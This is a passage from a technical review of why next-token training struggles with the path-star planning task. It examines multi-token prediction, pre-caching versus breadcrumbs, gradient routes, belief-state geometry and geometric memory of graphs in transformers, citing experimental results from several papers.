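The comparison with the extra target still holds, but in a weaker form. Averaged over its two parts, next-token loss raises $w(1)$ at a rate of about 0.06 at the start, while the extra target raises it at 0.4, nearly seven times as fast. When Huang and colleagues trained the two-layer model, the predecessor lookup appeared at the positions the circuit needs with the extra target, but not with next-token loss alone. So next-token training does fail in this model, but Theorem 3 doesn't establish why.

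### How far the analysis reaches

The separation between the layers comes partly from the fixed arrangement in the analysis, where the extra prediction uses only layer 1's output and the next-token prediction uses that output only through layer 2. Huang and colleagues chose this arrangement because a less restricted two-layer model had learned it. A standard transformer adds the output of every layer to a running total from which it makes its predictions, so even next-token loss has a direct path to the first layer. In the usual form of multi-token prediction, which their larger experiments use, all the output heads sit on top of the last layer, so the gradient of an extra target also passes through the later layers.

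Theorem 2 also relies on an unrealistic training schedule. The schedule trains layer 1 without the next-token loss, freezes that layer, and then trains layer 2 on the first node alone. Real training applies all the losses to all the layers at once. The theorem describes the limit of training but does not establish how long training takes to approach it.

The zero starting weights matter too. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) studied a similar two-layer transformer on random sequences in which each token depends on one earlier token, its parent. The model predicted only the token that comes after the sequence. Layer 1 started at zero, but layer 2 started with a slight preference for matching equal tokens. They proved that, under these conditions, training on this single target teaches layer 1 to attend from each token to its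 parent. If the parent is always the preceding token, layer 1 learns the predecessor lookup.

The gradient that trains layer 1 to do this lookup is proportional to $\beta_0$, so it is small when layer 2 has only a slight preference and zero when layer 2 starts at exactly zero, as in Theorem 3. A proof that starts there therefore omits one useful training signal. The result of Nichani and colleagues shows that next-token loss can, in at least some cases, train an early layer to retrieve information that a later layer uses. It doesn't show that a slight preference would make the path-star task learnable, because their task requires no search back from a goal and they used an artificial schedule that trained one layer at a time.

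Results from a path-finding task support the same conclusion. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer decoder-only transformer on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes, using ordinary next-token loss. Each input listed the shuffled edges, then the goal, then the root, the same order as in the path-star task. The model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

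The model found the path by working backwards from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read information from the model's internal vectors. At the positions where the model predicts the path, the classifiers could not identify the goal before layer 1 but identified it perfectly afterwards. Each of the five later layers could then climb one level of the tree. To check this, they replaced the output of an attention head with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant level. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept almost all its performance. On longer paths, it also traced parts of the tree at other positions and joined them, and it fell back on predicting that the next node was not a dead end.

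In this experiment, next-token loss trained layer 1 to bring in the goal, which Huang and colleagues say it discourages. Several differences from the path-star task could explain the success. The trees vary in shape and their paths branch, so the training data contain searches of many lengths. Brinkmann and colleagues also used different tokens for a node at the beginning and at the end of an edge, which makes the edges easier to match. The result fits Frydenlund's account well. If next-token gradients do turn early layers away from the goal, they do so only with some training data.

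Writing out the backward path also removes the need to coordinate two layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a tree task in which the model writes the path from the goal to the root, and then the same path from the root to the goal. One attention layer with two heads is enough, but the model must also learn when to switch from the first stage to the second.

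Huang and colleagues looked for signs of their mechanism in a standard transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. They trained it on a million path-star graphs, each with five arms of four nodes after the start. With next-token loss, it reached 97% accuracy on the training data and 20%, the chance rate, on new graphs. With two extra targets, it reached 100% on both. When choosing the first node, the successful model attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4, while the failed one attended mainly to the start, in layers 7 and 8.

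This shows that the successful model uses the goal, as any correct solution must, but not that the extra targets worked by sending gradients around the later layers. The attention maps describe the models after training, and Huang and colleagues did not alter the attention to see whether the answer changed.

### Another account of the extra gradient

*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), an earlier theoretical paper, described the effect of extra targets differently. It argued that they help transformers learn which nodes can reach which others, including connections that no single training path contains. Huang and colleagues call that analysis largely qualitative and note that its predictions share one output head.

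In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) find that the additional gradient can also teach a model steps that don't exist. They trained a small linear model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. One matrix predicted the next state, and another used that prediction to predict the state after it. With next-state targets alone, the model learned only the steps it had seen. With targets two steps ahead, it also strengthened the step from A to D, which is on neither path. D leads to E, as C does, so predicting D after A also improves the prediction of E.

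According to Zhong and colleagues, the same gradient makes a model's internal states more alike when they lead to the same future. In random graphs of 100 nodes, they compared states that had different next tokens but the same token after that. The average similarity between these states was 0.051 after next-token training and 0.232 when the model also predicted the second token. Greater similarity can help a model recognize when different histories lead to equivalent situations, but the linear example shows that it can also make the intermediate steps harder to distinguish.

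In the path-star task, the arms never meet after the start, so two arms of the same graph can't share a future in this way. The example still shows that an extra target does more than make the next-token signal cleaner. It trains the model to do whatever helps predict the later token, and in the smallest path-star graph, the most direct way to predict that token is to look up the goal.

### Longer arms

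Theorem 2 depends on the coincidence that, with two nodes after the start, the token after next is the goal, which is always in the same place in the question. With four nodes after the start, the coincidence disappears, but two-token prediction still succeeded. On the arm s → a → b → c → g, the extra target when the model chooses a is b. Like a, b appears only in the shuffled edge list, so predicting it doesn't directly train layer 1 to look up g. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the main experimental result, the rise from 50% to 100%.

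The extra targets at later positions suggest an explanation:

| Nodes revealed so far | Extra target | Shortest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| s, a, b | g | Copy the goal from the question |
| s, a | c | One lookup back from g |
| s | b | Two lookups back from g |

Finding a takes three lookups back from g, so each target needs at most one more lookup than the one before it. Teacher forcing doesn't disrupt this sequence, because a model given a needs two lookups to reach c by following edges forwards, but only one by going back from the goal. In effect, the extra targets provide the shorter searches that Frydenlund considers necessary. The first extra target also trains the model to look up the goal, as in Theorem 2, though from a different position.

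If this view is right, two-token prediction should work less well on longer arms. With nine nodes after the start, most of the extra targets can be found with two forward lookups from a revealed node but take many backward lookups from the goal, so a version of the local shortcut would again be the easiest method. Predicting more tokens at once would fill in the missing steps.

Extra targets are not always enough. In *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) gave a six-layer transformer enough of them that, when choosing the first node, it was also trained to predict the node just before the goal. When it predicted each future token separately, it solved graphs with two arms of four nodes after the start, but failed with two arms of nine and with five arms of four. Huang and colleagues reached 100% on five arms of four with fewer extra targets.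 Their network had eight layers and about twice as many parameters, and it used a simple linear output for each future token, whereas Ahn and colleagues added a transformer block for each. An output with its own block can do part of the search, which may leave the shared layers with less to learn.

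## The view that next-token loss does train features for later tokens

Next-token training is less short-sighted than the explanations so far suggest. Transformers trained this way often compute things that the next token does not require. Although each prediction targets only the next token, its loss also trains the model's computation at earlier positions. For example, the loss on the fiftieth token also trains what the model does at the tenth.

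### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

A transformer uses the vector at each position to predict the next token, and later positions also read that vector through attention. If storing different information at position 10 would improve the prediction at position 50, the gradient of the loss at position 50 flows back through attention to the weights that produced position 10's vector. The training loss averages over all positions, so position 10's own prediction gets no more weight than any later one.

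The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* illustrates this with the words "The Eiffel Tower". The next word is very probably "is", but language models already retrieve facts about the tower, such as its location, that help only in predicting later words. The post argues that training trades some accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later ones. Commenters add that this trade-off occurs only when the model's capacity is limited.

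The post also distinguishes preparing for later tokens from steering towards them. The training text is fixed, so a model's prediction can't change the tokens that follow. The gradient therefore never rewards a model for choosing a token that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. In the path-star task, preparation would be enough, because the correct first node is itself a token the model is trained to predict.

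*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) examines the extent to which training produces this preparation. It contrasts two explanations for why a position's vector helps later predictions. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the loss at later positions sends gradient back through attention, which trains the model to compute a feature at one position that only later positions use. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help predict later tokens, so the model needs no separate preparation.

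### Training with the backward signal cut

Wu and colleagues introduced myopic training to separate the two. Each position still reads the vectors at earlier positions, but the training program treats those vectors as constants when it computes the gradient. A later loss can then change how the model uses earlier vectors, but not what the earlier positions store for it. The difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training measures how much pre-caching helps.

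They first built a task that should require it. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is irrelevant at position $n$ but may be needed at the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position in layer 1 and add ten of them in layer 2. If layer 1 doesn't compute the sines in advance, layer 2 has to compute all ten at once from the raw numbers, which is much harder.

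With $p = 0.3$, ordinary training reached a normalized loss of 0.003, while myopic training reached 1.03. A model that always output zero would score 1.26. Ordinary training also taught the model to pre-cache at $p = 0.01$, when the chance that any of the next ten positions uses a given sine is only about 10%. Linear probes (simple regressions on the model's internal vectors) recovered each sine at its own position after layer 1. The probes could not have computed the sines from $x$ themselves, since $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ are almost uncorrelated.

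The difference was much smaller for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model given only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of context. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text and fell behind later, as would be expected if it used all its computation to predict the next token.

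Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens the prediction of the next one. They trained another model only to predict the next token, using the frozen ordinary model's vectors for earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do.

Pre-caching appeared to matter more in larger models. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the Pythia language models, the difference between the two kinds of training grew as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what myopic training from scratch would have produced. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same trend in informal runs on four pairs of models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters,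 but gives no figures and warns against treating the runs as strong evidence.

The gradient from later text also matters in a different design. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a model that stores a vector for each finished sentence and uses these vectors to predict later sentences. Cutting the gradient from later sentences to the stored vectors raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, from 29.8 to 35.0, which is an increase of about 0.16 in the loss.

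### Three routes for the gradient

Myopic training removes pre-caching, but useful features can still arise because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A computation it learns for one position can therefore also appear at positions that don't need it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls this circuit sharing and distinguishes it from pre-caching.

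Their method follows one vector $r$, at position $i$ after a chosen layer. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same loss with a stop-gradient on $r$. The stop-gradient leaves the value of $r$ unchanged in the forward computation but blocks every gradient that would pass back through it. The gradient for the model's weights then splits into three parts:

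$$\text{direct} = \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j>i} \left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_{j} \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

The first part goes through $r$ to the prediction at the same position. The second goes through $r$ to later predictions. The third contains everything that bypasses $r$. The three add up to the full gradient because the stop-gradient terms cancel.

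A network with two positions and one weight $w$ shows the difference. Position 1 stores $h_1 = w x_1$, and position 2 stores $h_2 = w x_2$. The first prediction is $h_1$. The second is $h_1 + h_2$, because position 2 also reads position 1. Each loss is half the squared error. Suppose that $w = 1$, $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ and the targets are 2 and 3.5. The first prediction is then exactly right, with error $e_1 = 0$, and the second is too low, with error $e_2 = -0.5$. Following the vector $h_1$ gives

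| Part | Path from the loss back to the weight | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | loss 1 → $h_1$ → $w$ | $e_1 x_1 = 0$ |
| Pre-cached | loss 2 → $h_1$ → $w$ | $e_2 x_1 = -1$ |
| Shared | loss 2 → $h_2$ → $w$ | $e_2 x_2 = -0.5$ |

Gradient descent raises $w$, which makes the first prediction slightly worse and the second better. If $e_2$ were also zero, all three parts would be zero.

### Cutting each route in small tasks

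Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching with myopic training. To block circuit sharing, they used separate weights for the first and second parts of the sequence, while still letting the second part read the first part's vectors. With both changes, nothing in the second part can influence the weights used for the first.

They trained two-layer transformers on two tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In Majority, ten random tokens come first, and the next ten are drawn from the token or tokens that have been most frequent. In Conditioned Majority, the last ten are drawn from the tokens that most often came right after the token A. Layer 1 has to mark each position that follows an A, and layer 2 has to collect the tokens at the marked positions. The mark doesn't help predict the random tokens, so the loss on those tokens doesn't directly train the model to compute it.

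The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the first token after the random ones.

| Task | Ordinary | Separate weights | Myopic | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 99 | 100 | 76 | 76 |

Only Conditioned Majority needs pre-caching, because layer 2 can do nothing useful until layer 1 has made the mark, while Majority needs a single layer of attention. In both tasks, probes recovered the relevant feature from the random half least reliably when Rofin and colleagues cut both routes. Restoring either route made recovery more reliable.

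### The Othello board

In larger tasks, a feature can receive gradient by all three routes, so Rofin and colleagues measured how much each contributed during ordinary training. They trained a model, used a linear probe to find the direction that represents a feature, and then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data. If $f_\theta$ is the feature's value in the current model and $f_{\theta^*}$ its value in the finished one, the mismatch is

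$$R = \tfrac12\,(f_\theta - f_{\theta^*})^2.$$

The influence of a gradient part $G$ is the inner product $\nabla R \cdot G$, summed over training. Because each update moves the weights against $G$, a positive influence means that $G$ moved the feature towards its final form. The calculation was adapted to Adam, the optimizer used in training.

They applied this to a six-layer transformer trained on random games of Othello, a board game in which the position determines the legal moves. The input lists only the moves, but earlier researchers had found that such models represent the board internally. Others had found that representation fragile, especially for boards that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues therefore divided the occupied squares by whether changing the owner of the piece would change the set of legal moves. These are the 95% confidence intervals for influence:

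| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The model represents squares that don't affect the next move, but less well, because they lack the direct signal. Pre-caching partly makes up for this, and circuit sharing seems to contribute more. For these squares, the midpoint of the interval for circuit sharing is about 6.4, compared with 1.8 for pre-caching. So a model can hold information that isn't needed for its next prediction mainly because the same weights use that information elsewhere. The figures come from a single training run and 16 central squares, and the influence varied widely during a game.

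### From children's stories to Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues next trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the myopic models gave the correct tokens less than half as much probability, on a geometric average. Probes nevertheless detected parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both kinds of model. Pre-caching contributed more than the direct signal to only one of the features tested, a token's position in the original story, and only in the middle layers.

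This difference, measured in a far smaller network, is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found. The two figures are not directly comparable because the data and the amount of training differed, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-caching matters only in large models.

Retraining a large language model to measure influence would take too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into many separate features, they identified 14,565 features that had a measurable effect. They removed each feature at the position where it was most active and recorded how far the model's predictions shifted. The score $Q$ is the total shift in later predictions divided by the shift in the immediate one, so a feature that mainly affects later predictions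 scores high. Most of the highest-scoring features, and many of the lowest-scoring ones, concerned program code and its structure.

Rofin and colleagues then tested whether high-scoring features explain look-ahead, the ability of a simple readout from a model's vector to predict words beyond the next one. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places past the next and measured how strongly each map relied on each feature. This reliance correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance. Features that mattered mostly to later positions contributed less to look-ahead than features that served the next token, which they regard as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

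The result shows that successful look-ahead is poor evidence of pre-caching, but it is weaker evidence that pre-caching is rare. For example, a feature that marks the start of a class definition may affect many later predictions without identifying any particular later word. $Q$ also describes what a feature does in the finished model, and a feature that now serves later positions may have developed through circuit sharing.

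### Whether the two jobs interfere

If one vector has to serve both the next prediction and later ones, using separate vectors might help. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) inserted an extra position after every input token. The model predicts the next token at the extra position, which only nearby later positions can read. The input position stores information for the rest of the text. Relative to the gradient from the immediate loss, input positions received more gradient from losses up to 512 tokens ahead than positions in a standard transformer did.

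The new design lowered the loss at all five sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Some of this gain comes from the extra computation. A control version did the same extra step but used one position for both prediction and storage. The separated version's loss was about 0.02 lower than the control's at every size, so the gain from separation did not grow with scale. Wu and colleagues found that preparing for later tokens raised GPT-2's loss by about the same amount, though the methods and data differ enough that the match may be a coincidence. Next-token training does make prediction and storage compete, but this appears to raise the loss only slightly.

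### Information about the whole future

Another argument is that a model must keep information about later tokens to reach the lowest possible loss. Two histories may give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. A model that discards the difference between the histories will predict those later tokens less accurately. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this reasoning to predict that training on next-token loss should produce belief states, which hold all the information from the past needed to predict the whole future.

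They tested it on sequences that repeat a three-step pattern of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. An ideal predictor moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. In the trained transformer, the distances between internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) but poorly matched the distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$).

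This information was spread across the layers and could not be recovered from the last one alone. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' proof that the vector a next-token predictor uses to make its prediction need not contain a belief state. Shai and colleagues also note that the argument is much clearer for recurrent networks, which must carry the past forward in one state, than for transformers, which can access earlier tokens directly.

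Large language models can form similar representations for sequences they meet only in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models long sequences from 40 artificial random processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more of the belief state than the next-token probabilities could explain. Replacing one belief state with another moved the model's next prediction towards the one the new state implied. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the information beyond the next token affects later predictions.

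All these arguments concern models that already predict well. They do not show that gradient descent will produce such a model, and on the path-star task it does not.

### What follows for the path-star task

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Rofin and colleagues measured gradient routes on path-star graphs, so this argument is an inference from their work and Bachmann and Nagarajan's account of the shortcut. In the arm s → a → b → c → g, the losses on b and c could in principle train the backward search that finds a, since their gradients reach the earlier position through attention. But once the local shortcut predicts b and c almost perfectly, the pre-cached gradient from those losses is close to zero, as in the two-position network when $e_2$ is zero.

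Circuit sharing doesn't make up for this, because the only circuit the later positions can share is the forward lookup, which can't determine which arm to take. The loss on the first node also sends gradient back to the positions that hold the edges, but those gradients cancel across examples until the model has learned part of a search.

Circuit sharing may also explain why easier sub-problems help. In teacherless training, the later positions learn short backward searches, and the model can use the same weights when it chooses the first node. Giving the first answer position its own weights would test this. If teacherless training then failed, circuit sharing would probably be the reason it succeeds when the weights are shared.

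The two views are therefore compatible. Next-token loss can train a feature for a later token if the feature makes that token easier to predict than it would be from the text in between alone. In Wu and colleagues' task, no later text supplies the missing sines, so the training signal for them remains, whereas in the path-star task the revealed node supplies everything the next prediction needs.

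Conditioned Majority lies between the two. Once the first output token is visible, the model can often predict the others by copying it, so they may add little to the training signal. Ordinary training succeeds anyway, presumably because computing the first output takes only two steps. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that models can learn short searches from the first node alone.

In ordinary text, the loss on later tokens stays well above zero, but much of it comes from text that can't be predicted, and the gradients from that part average out however long training continues. Only the loss that an earlier computation could remove consistently trains the model to compute features for later tokens.

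## Does the failure persist when facts are stored in the weights?

In the path-star experiments, each prompt contained a new graph, so a model could learn how to search but not memorize the graph. Language models more often reason from facts stored in their weights during training. To say where Ana's mother was born, a model may have to recall who the mother is and then recall that person's birthplace, without writing down the mother's name. The intermediate step is hidden, as in the path-star task, but the facts stay the same from one example to the next.

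Storing facts in the weights makes a large difference, but it does not always help. Transformers that memorized an enormous path-star graph easily found the first node, but those trained on paths through one fixed graph had difficulty joining paths that had appeared separately in training. On questions that combine two facts, a single next-token target in the wrong place reduced one network's average peak accuracy from 93% to zero.

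### Learning a graph from its paths

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on paths through a single directed graph, which never appeared in the prompt. Each training sequence named a source and a target and then listed a path between them. At test time, the model had to produce a valid path for a new source and target.

To choose the next node $k$ on a path from the current node $i$ to a target $t$, a model needs to know that an edge leads from $i$ to $k$ (adjacency) and that $k$ can reach $t$ (reachability). Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can store both relations and produce valid paths almost every time, if its vectors have about as many dimensions as the graph has nodes.

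To study learning, they simplified the transformer until its score for each candidate was a sum of two table entries:

$$\text{score}(k) = W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{t,k}.$$

The first table can hold adjacency and the second reachability. Let $N_{i,t,k}$ be the number of training steps from $i$ to $k$ on paths to $t$, and let $N_{i,t}$ be the number of steps from $i$ to any node on paths to $t$. The slope of the total next-token loss with respect to a reachability entry is

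$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^V_{t,k}} = \sum_i N_{i,t}\,p(k \mid i,t) - \sum_i N_{i,t,k}.$$

If no training path to $t$ steps onto $k$, the second sum is zero and the slope is positive (or zero, if the training data contain no path to $t$). Gradient descent then never raises the entry, even if $k$ can reach $t$.

Suppose the training data contain the paths A → B → C and C → D → E. Node B can reach E through C, but no training path to E contains B, so the model treats B as if it had no route to E. When the model has to find a path from A to E, the adjacency table correctly lists B as a neighbour of A. But if A has another neighbour that cannot reach E, the reachability table does not favour B over that neighbour.

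Wang and colleagues tested full transformers with up to six layers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, and grouped the test pairs by how much chaining they required. In the easier pairs, the source or one of its neighbours had appeared in a training path to the target, somewhere after the path's first node. Accuracy on the remaining pairs was much lower in most cases, and adding layers did not fix this. In the one-layer models, the weights for true but unobserved connections were about the same as those for connections that did not exist. The models did almost perfectly on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle that the researchers turned into a graph of 73 states, but none of its test pairs required this kind of chaining.

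Wang and colleagues explain the failure by the fact that copying the frequencies in the training paths gives the lowest possible loss, so a model that also favoured unobserved connections would have a higher loss. This is true wherever the training data contain the same current node and target. In the example, however, the only training steps towards E start at C and D, and neither has an edge to B. Adjacency already makes B improbable there, so a higher reachability score for B would barely raise the loss. Learning connections like this one doesn't reduce the loss, but it barely increases it either, so a model that stored the graph in another form might learn them anyway. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* tested another possible remedy, extra prediction targets, on graphs of this kind.

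### Teaching a model to abandon an impossible step

A model that has learned reachability incompletely sometimes writes a step for which the graph has no edge. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, trained models to output a special abort token after such a step. They added training examples that consist of a valid partial path, one step along an edge that doesn't exist, and the abort token. Only the abort token counts towards the loss on these examples, so the model doesn't learn to produce the wrong step. During generation, an outside program discards any attempt that contains the abort token and restarts the model from the original prompt.

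Recognizing a bad step requires a different computation from choosing a good one. Suppose the graph contains the edges $p \to i$ and $p' \to i'$ but not $p \to i'$ or $p' \to i$. If the model scored each step by adding a number for its first node to a number for its second, the two valid steps would have the same total score as the two invalid ones:

$$[f(p)+g(i)] + [f(p')+g(i')] = [f(p)+g(i')] + [f(p')+g(i)].$$

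No threshold could then separate the two valid steps from the two invalid ones. The model has to combine the two nodes in some other way, and the trained models did. After an invalid step, they gave the abort token an average probability of 98.7%. Blocking attention to the previous node cut this to 0.8%, and replacing the previous node with one that made the step valid cut it to 0.1%.

After abort training, the largest model returned a valid path for 98.9% to 99.7% of test pairs when allowed to restart, depending on the size of the graph. It needed only 1.03 to 1.09 attempts per path on average. A model without abort training returned a valid path for 95.0% to 98.3% of pairs, using a program that also restarted when an attempt ended at the wrong node. On graphs of 500 nodes, however, abort training lowered the single-attempt success rate of the two smaller models by about 11 percentage points.

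Feng and colleagues point out that retrying can compensate for incomplete reachability information. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $\pi$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. With $\pi = 0.3$ and ten attempts, this is about 97%. But the model still hasn't learned which nodes lead to the target. It only has to recognize missing edges, which it can do from adjacency alone, and guess again. Guessing takes many attempts when a path has many plausible wrong turns. The reported gains also combine all test pairs, so they do not show how much retrying helps on the pairs that need chaining.

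### A path-star graph with 10,000 arms

Next-token training can succeed even on the task that was designed to make it fail. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* describes a version in which all examples come from a single, very large path-star graph. Some examples teach the edges one at a time by giving the model a node and requiring it to output the node's neighbour. Others give the last node of an arm and require the model to output the whole arm, beginning at the start node. The models trained on complete paths for 75% of the arms and were tested on the rest, for which they had seen every edge but never a complete path.

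The largest graphs had 10,000 arms, so a random guess at the first node would be right 0.01% of the time. On graphs of about 50,000 nodes, accuracy on the unseen arms was as high as 100%. Both a 12-layer transformer and Mamba succeeded. When the graph was in the prompt, the same kinds of network could not learn to choose between two arms.

The researchers considered two explanations for the model's success. The first was that the local shortcut might be harder to learn when a model has to recall each edge from its weights, so training on the later nodes could still teach the backward search. If so, the model should learn the nodes nearest the goal first, as happened under teacherless training, but it learned them in no particular order. The second was that the first node is not hard to learn in this setting. When the researchers removed the later nodes from the loss and trained on only the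 edges and the first node, accuracy on unseen arms still reached as much as 100%.

So Bachmann and Nagarajan's account goes wrong at its second stage. Even if the shortcut uses up the signal from the later nodes, the model doesn't need that signal. It also didn't have the range of shorter searches that Frydenlund considers necessary, because all the arms in a graph had the same length. The edge examples gave it some help that the original task lacks, since they directly teach single steps backwards along an arm, but learning each step separately is not the same as learning to chain them. In the longest arms, which have ten nodes counting the start, the first node is eight lookups back from the goal. If the model had to chain eight lookups, the arguments about exponential search would predict failure.

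### Lookup memory and geometric memory

According to the paper, the model stores the graph in a form that puts the first node only one step from the goal, so it doesn't chain lookups.

In the usual picture of how a network stores facts, each node has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, called its embedding, which is nearly perpendicular to all the others. A separate matrix records which nodes are neighbours, and the score for the pair $u, v$ is

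$$\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad \text{where } W = \sum_{(u,v)\,\in\,\text{edges}} \Phi(u)\,\Phi(v)^\top.$$

The score is high only if the graph has an edge between the two nodes. The paper calls this associative memory, and it works like a lookup table. In the arm s → a → b → c → g, it connects g to c, c to b and b to a, but it doesn't connect g directly to a.

In geometric memory, the embeddings encode the graph's structure, and the score is $\Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$. Nodes that are close in the graph have similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training. If the vectors for all the nodes on an arm point in roughly the same direction, the model can find the first node by checking which neighbour of the start is most similar to the goal.

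A small calculation shows how edges alone can produce such similarities. If the start is left out, the other nodes can be treated as separate chains, each with the form a–b–c–g. The lookup memory is a table with a 1 for every pair of neighbours. Any such table can be written as a sum of patterns, its eigenvectors, each multiplied by a strength. The strongest pattern for one chain has strength 1.62 and gives a, b, c and g the values 0.37, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.37. If the memory keeps only this pattern for each chain, the score for a pair of nodes is 1.62 times the product of their values.

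| Pair of nodes | Lookup table | Strongest pattern only |
|---|---|---|
| a and b, joined by an edge | 1 | 0.36 |
| a and c, two steps apart | 0 | 0.36 |
| a and g, three steps apart | 0 | 0.22 |
| a and a node on another arm | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the weaker patterns connects the two ends of the arm while keeping different arms separate. It also loses precision, because a now scores the same with its neighbour b as with c. A model that has to recall exact edges must keep some of the weaker patterns or store part of the graph as a lookup table.

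This also suggests why models succeed when the graph is stored in the weights but fail when it is given in the prompt. When each prompt contains a new graph with random node numbers, node 6 may share an arm with node 0 in one example and not in the next. No fixed embedding can record which nodes share an arm, so the model would have to work this out for each graph it reads.

### Evidence for the geometry

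The trained transformer gave an arm's last node an embedding more similar to that of the arm's first node than to those of other arms' first nodes, even when the model had never seen the arm's complete path.

More remarkably, the pattern also appeared in models trained only on edges, where no training target depended on which distant nodes shared an arm. When the researchers then fine-tuned such a model to predict first nodes, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen arms before its performance collapsed. They attribute the collapse to fine-tuning, which is known to damage stored facts, and they avoided it in their main experiments by mixing the two kinds of example. The brief high accuracy is good evidence that edge training had already organized the graph, but it does not show that training on edges first is a dependable way to teach path-finding.

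In another test, the researchers froze the embeddings at arbitrary values, which prevented the graph's structure from forming there. The model could still have stored the edges as a lookup table and learned to chain the lookups, or built a geometry in a later layer. It did neither, and failed the path task even after 50,000 passes through the data. This fits the view that chained lookups are hard to learn. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and freezing the embeddings may also have hindered training in other ways.

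On the large graphs, models also needed to train on each edge in both directions, as "a, then b" and as "b, then a". Models trained only on forward edges struggled to produce paths in either direction. Those trained only on reversed edges had some success at writing a path from the goal back to the start, but failed at the forward task. Language models have a related weakness, often called the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned to recall B from A can't recall A from B. In much smaller graphs, a geometry formed even when the model trained on only one direction. The paper therefore leaves open whether the missing direction damages the geometry in large graphs or only the model's ability to use it.

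The question in the paper's title is why a geometry forms at all. Ease of learning doesn't explain it, because in tiny networks a lookup table could form within two updates, while a geometry took 100 or more. Compactness doesn't explain it either, because a path-star graph has one fewer edge than nodes, so a list of its edges takes up little space. The effect also depends on the training settings. On a ring of 15 nodes, a network that started with large random embeddings and trained at a low learning rate stored the edges purely as a lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay, which penalizes large weights, brought the geometry back.

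The edges-only result is a clear case of a model learning more from next-token loss than its targets require. Neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing, as Rofin and colleagues define them, obviously explains this, because each training example is a single pair of nodes with no later tokens to prepare for.

### Questions that combine two facts

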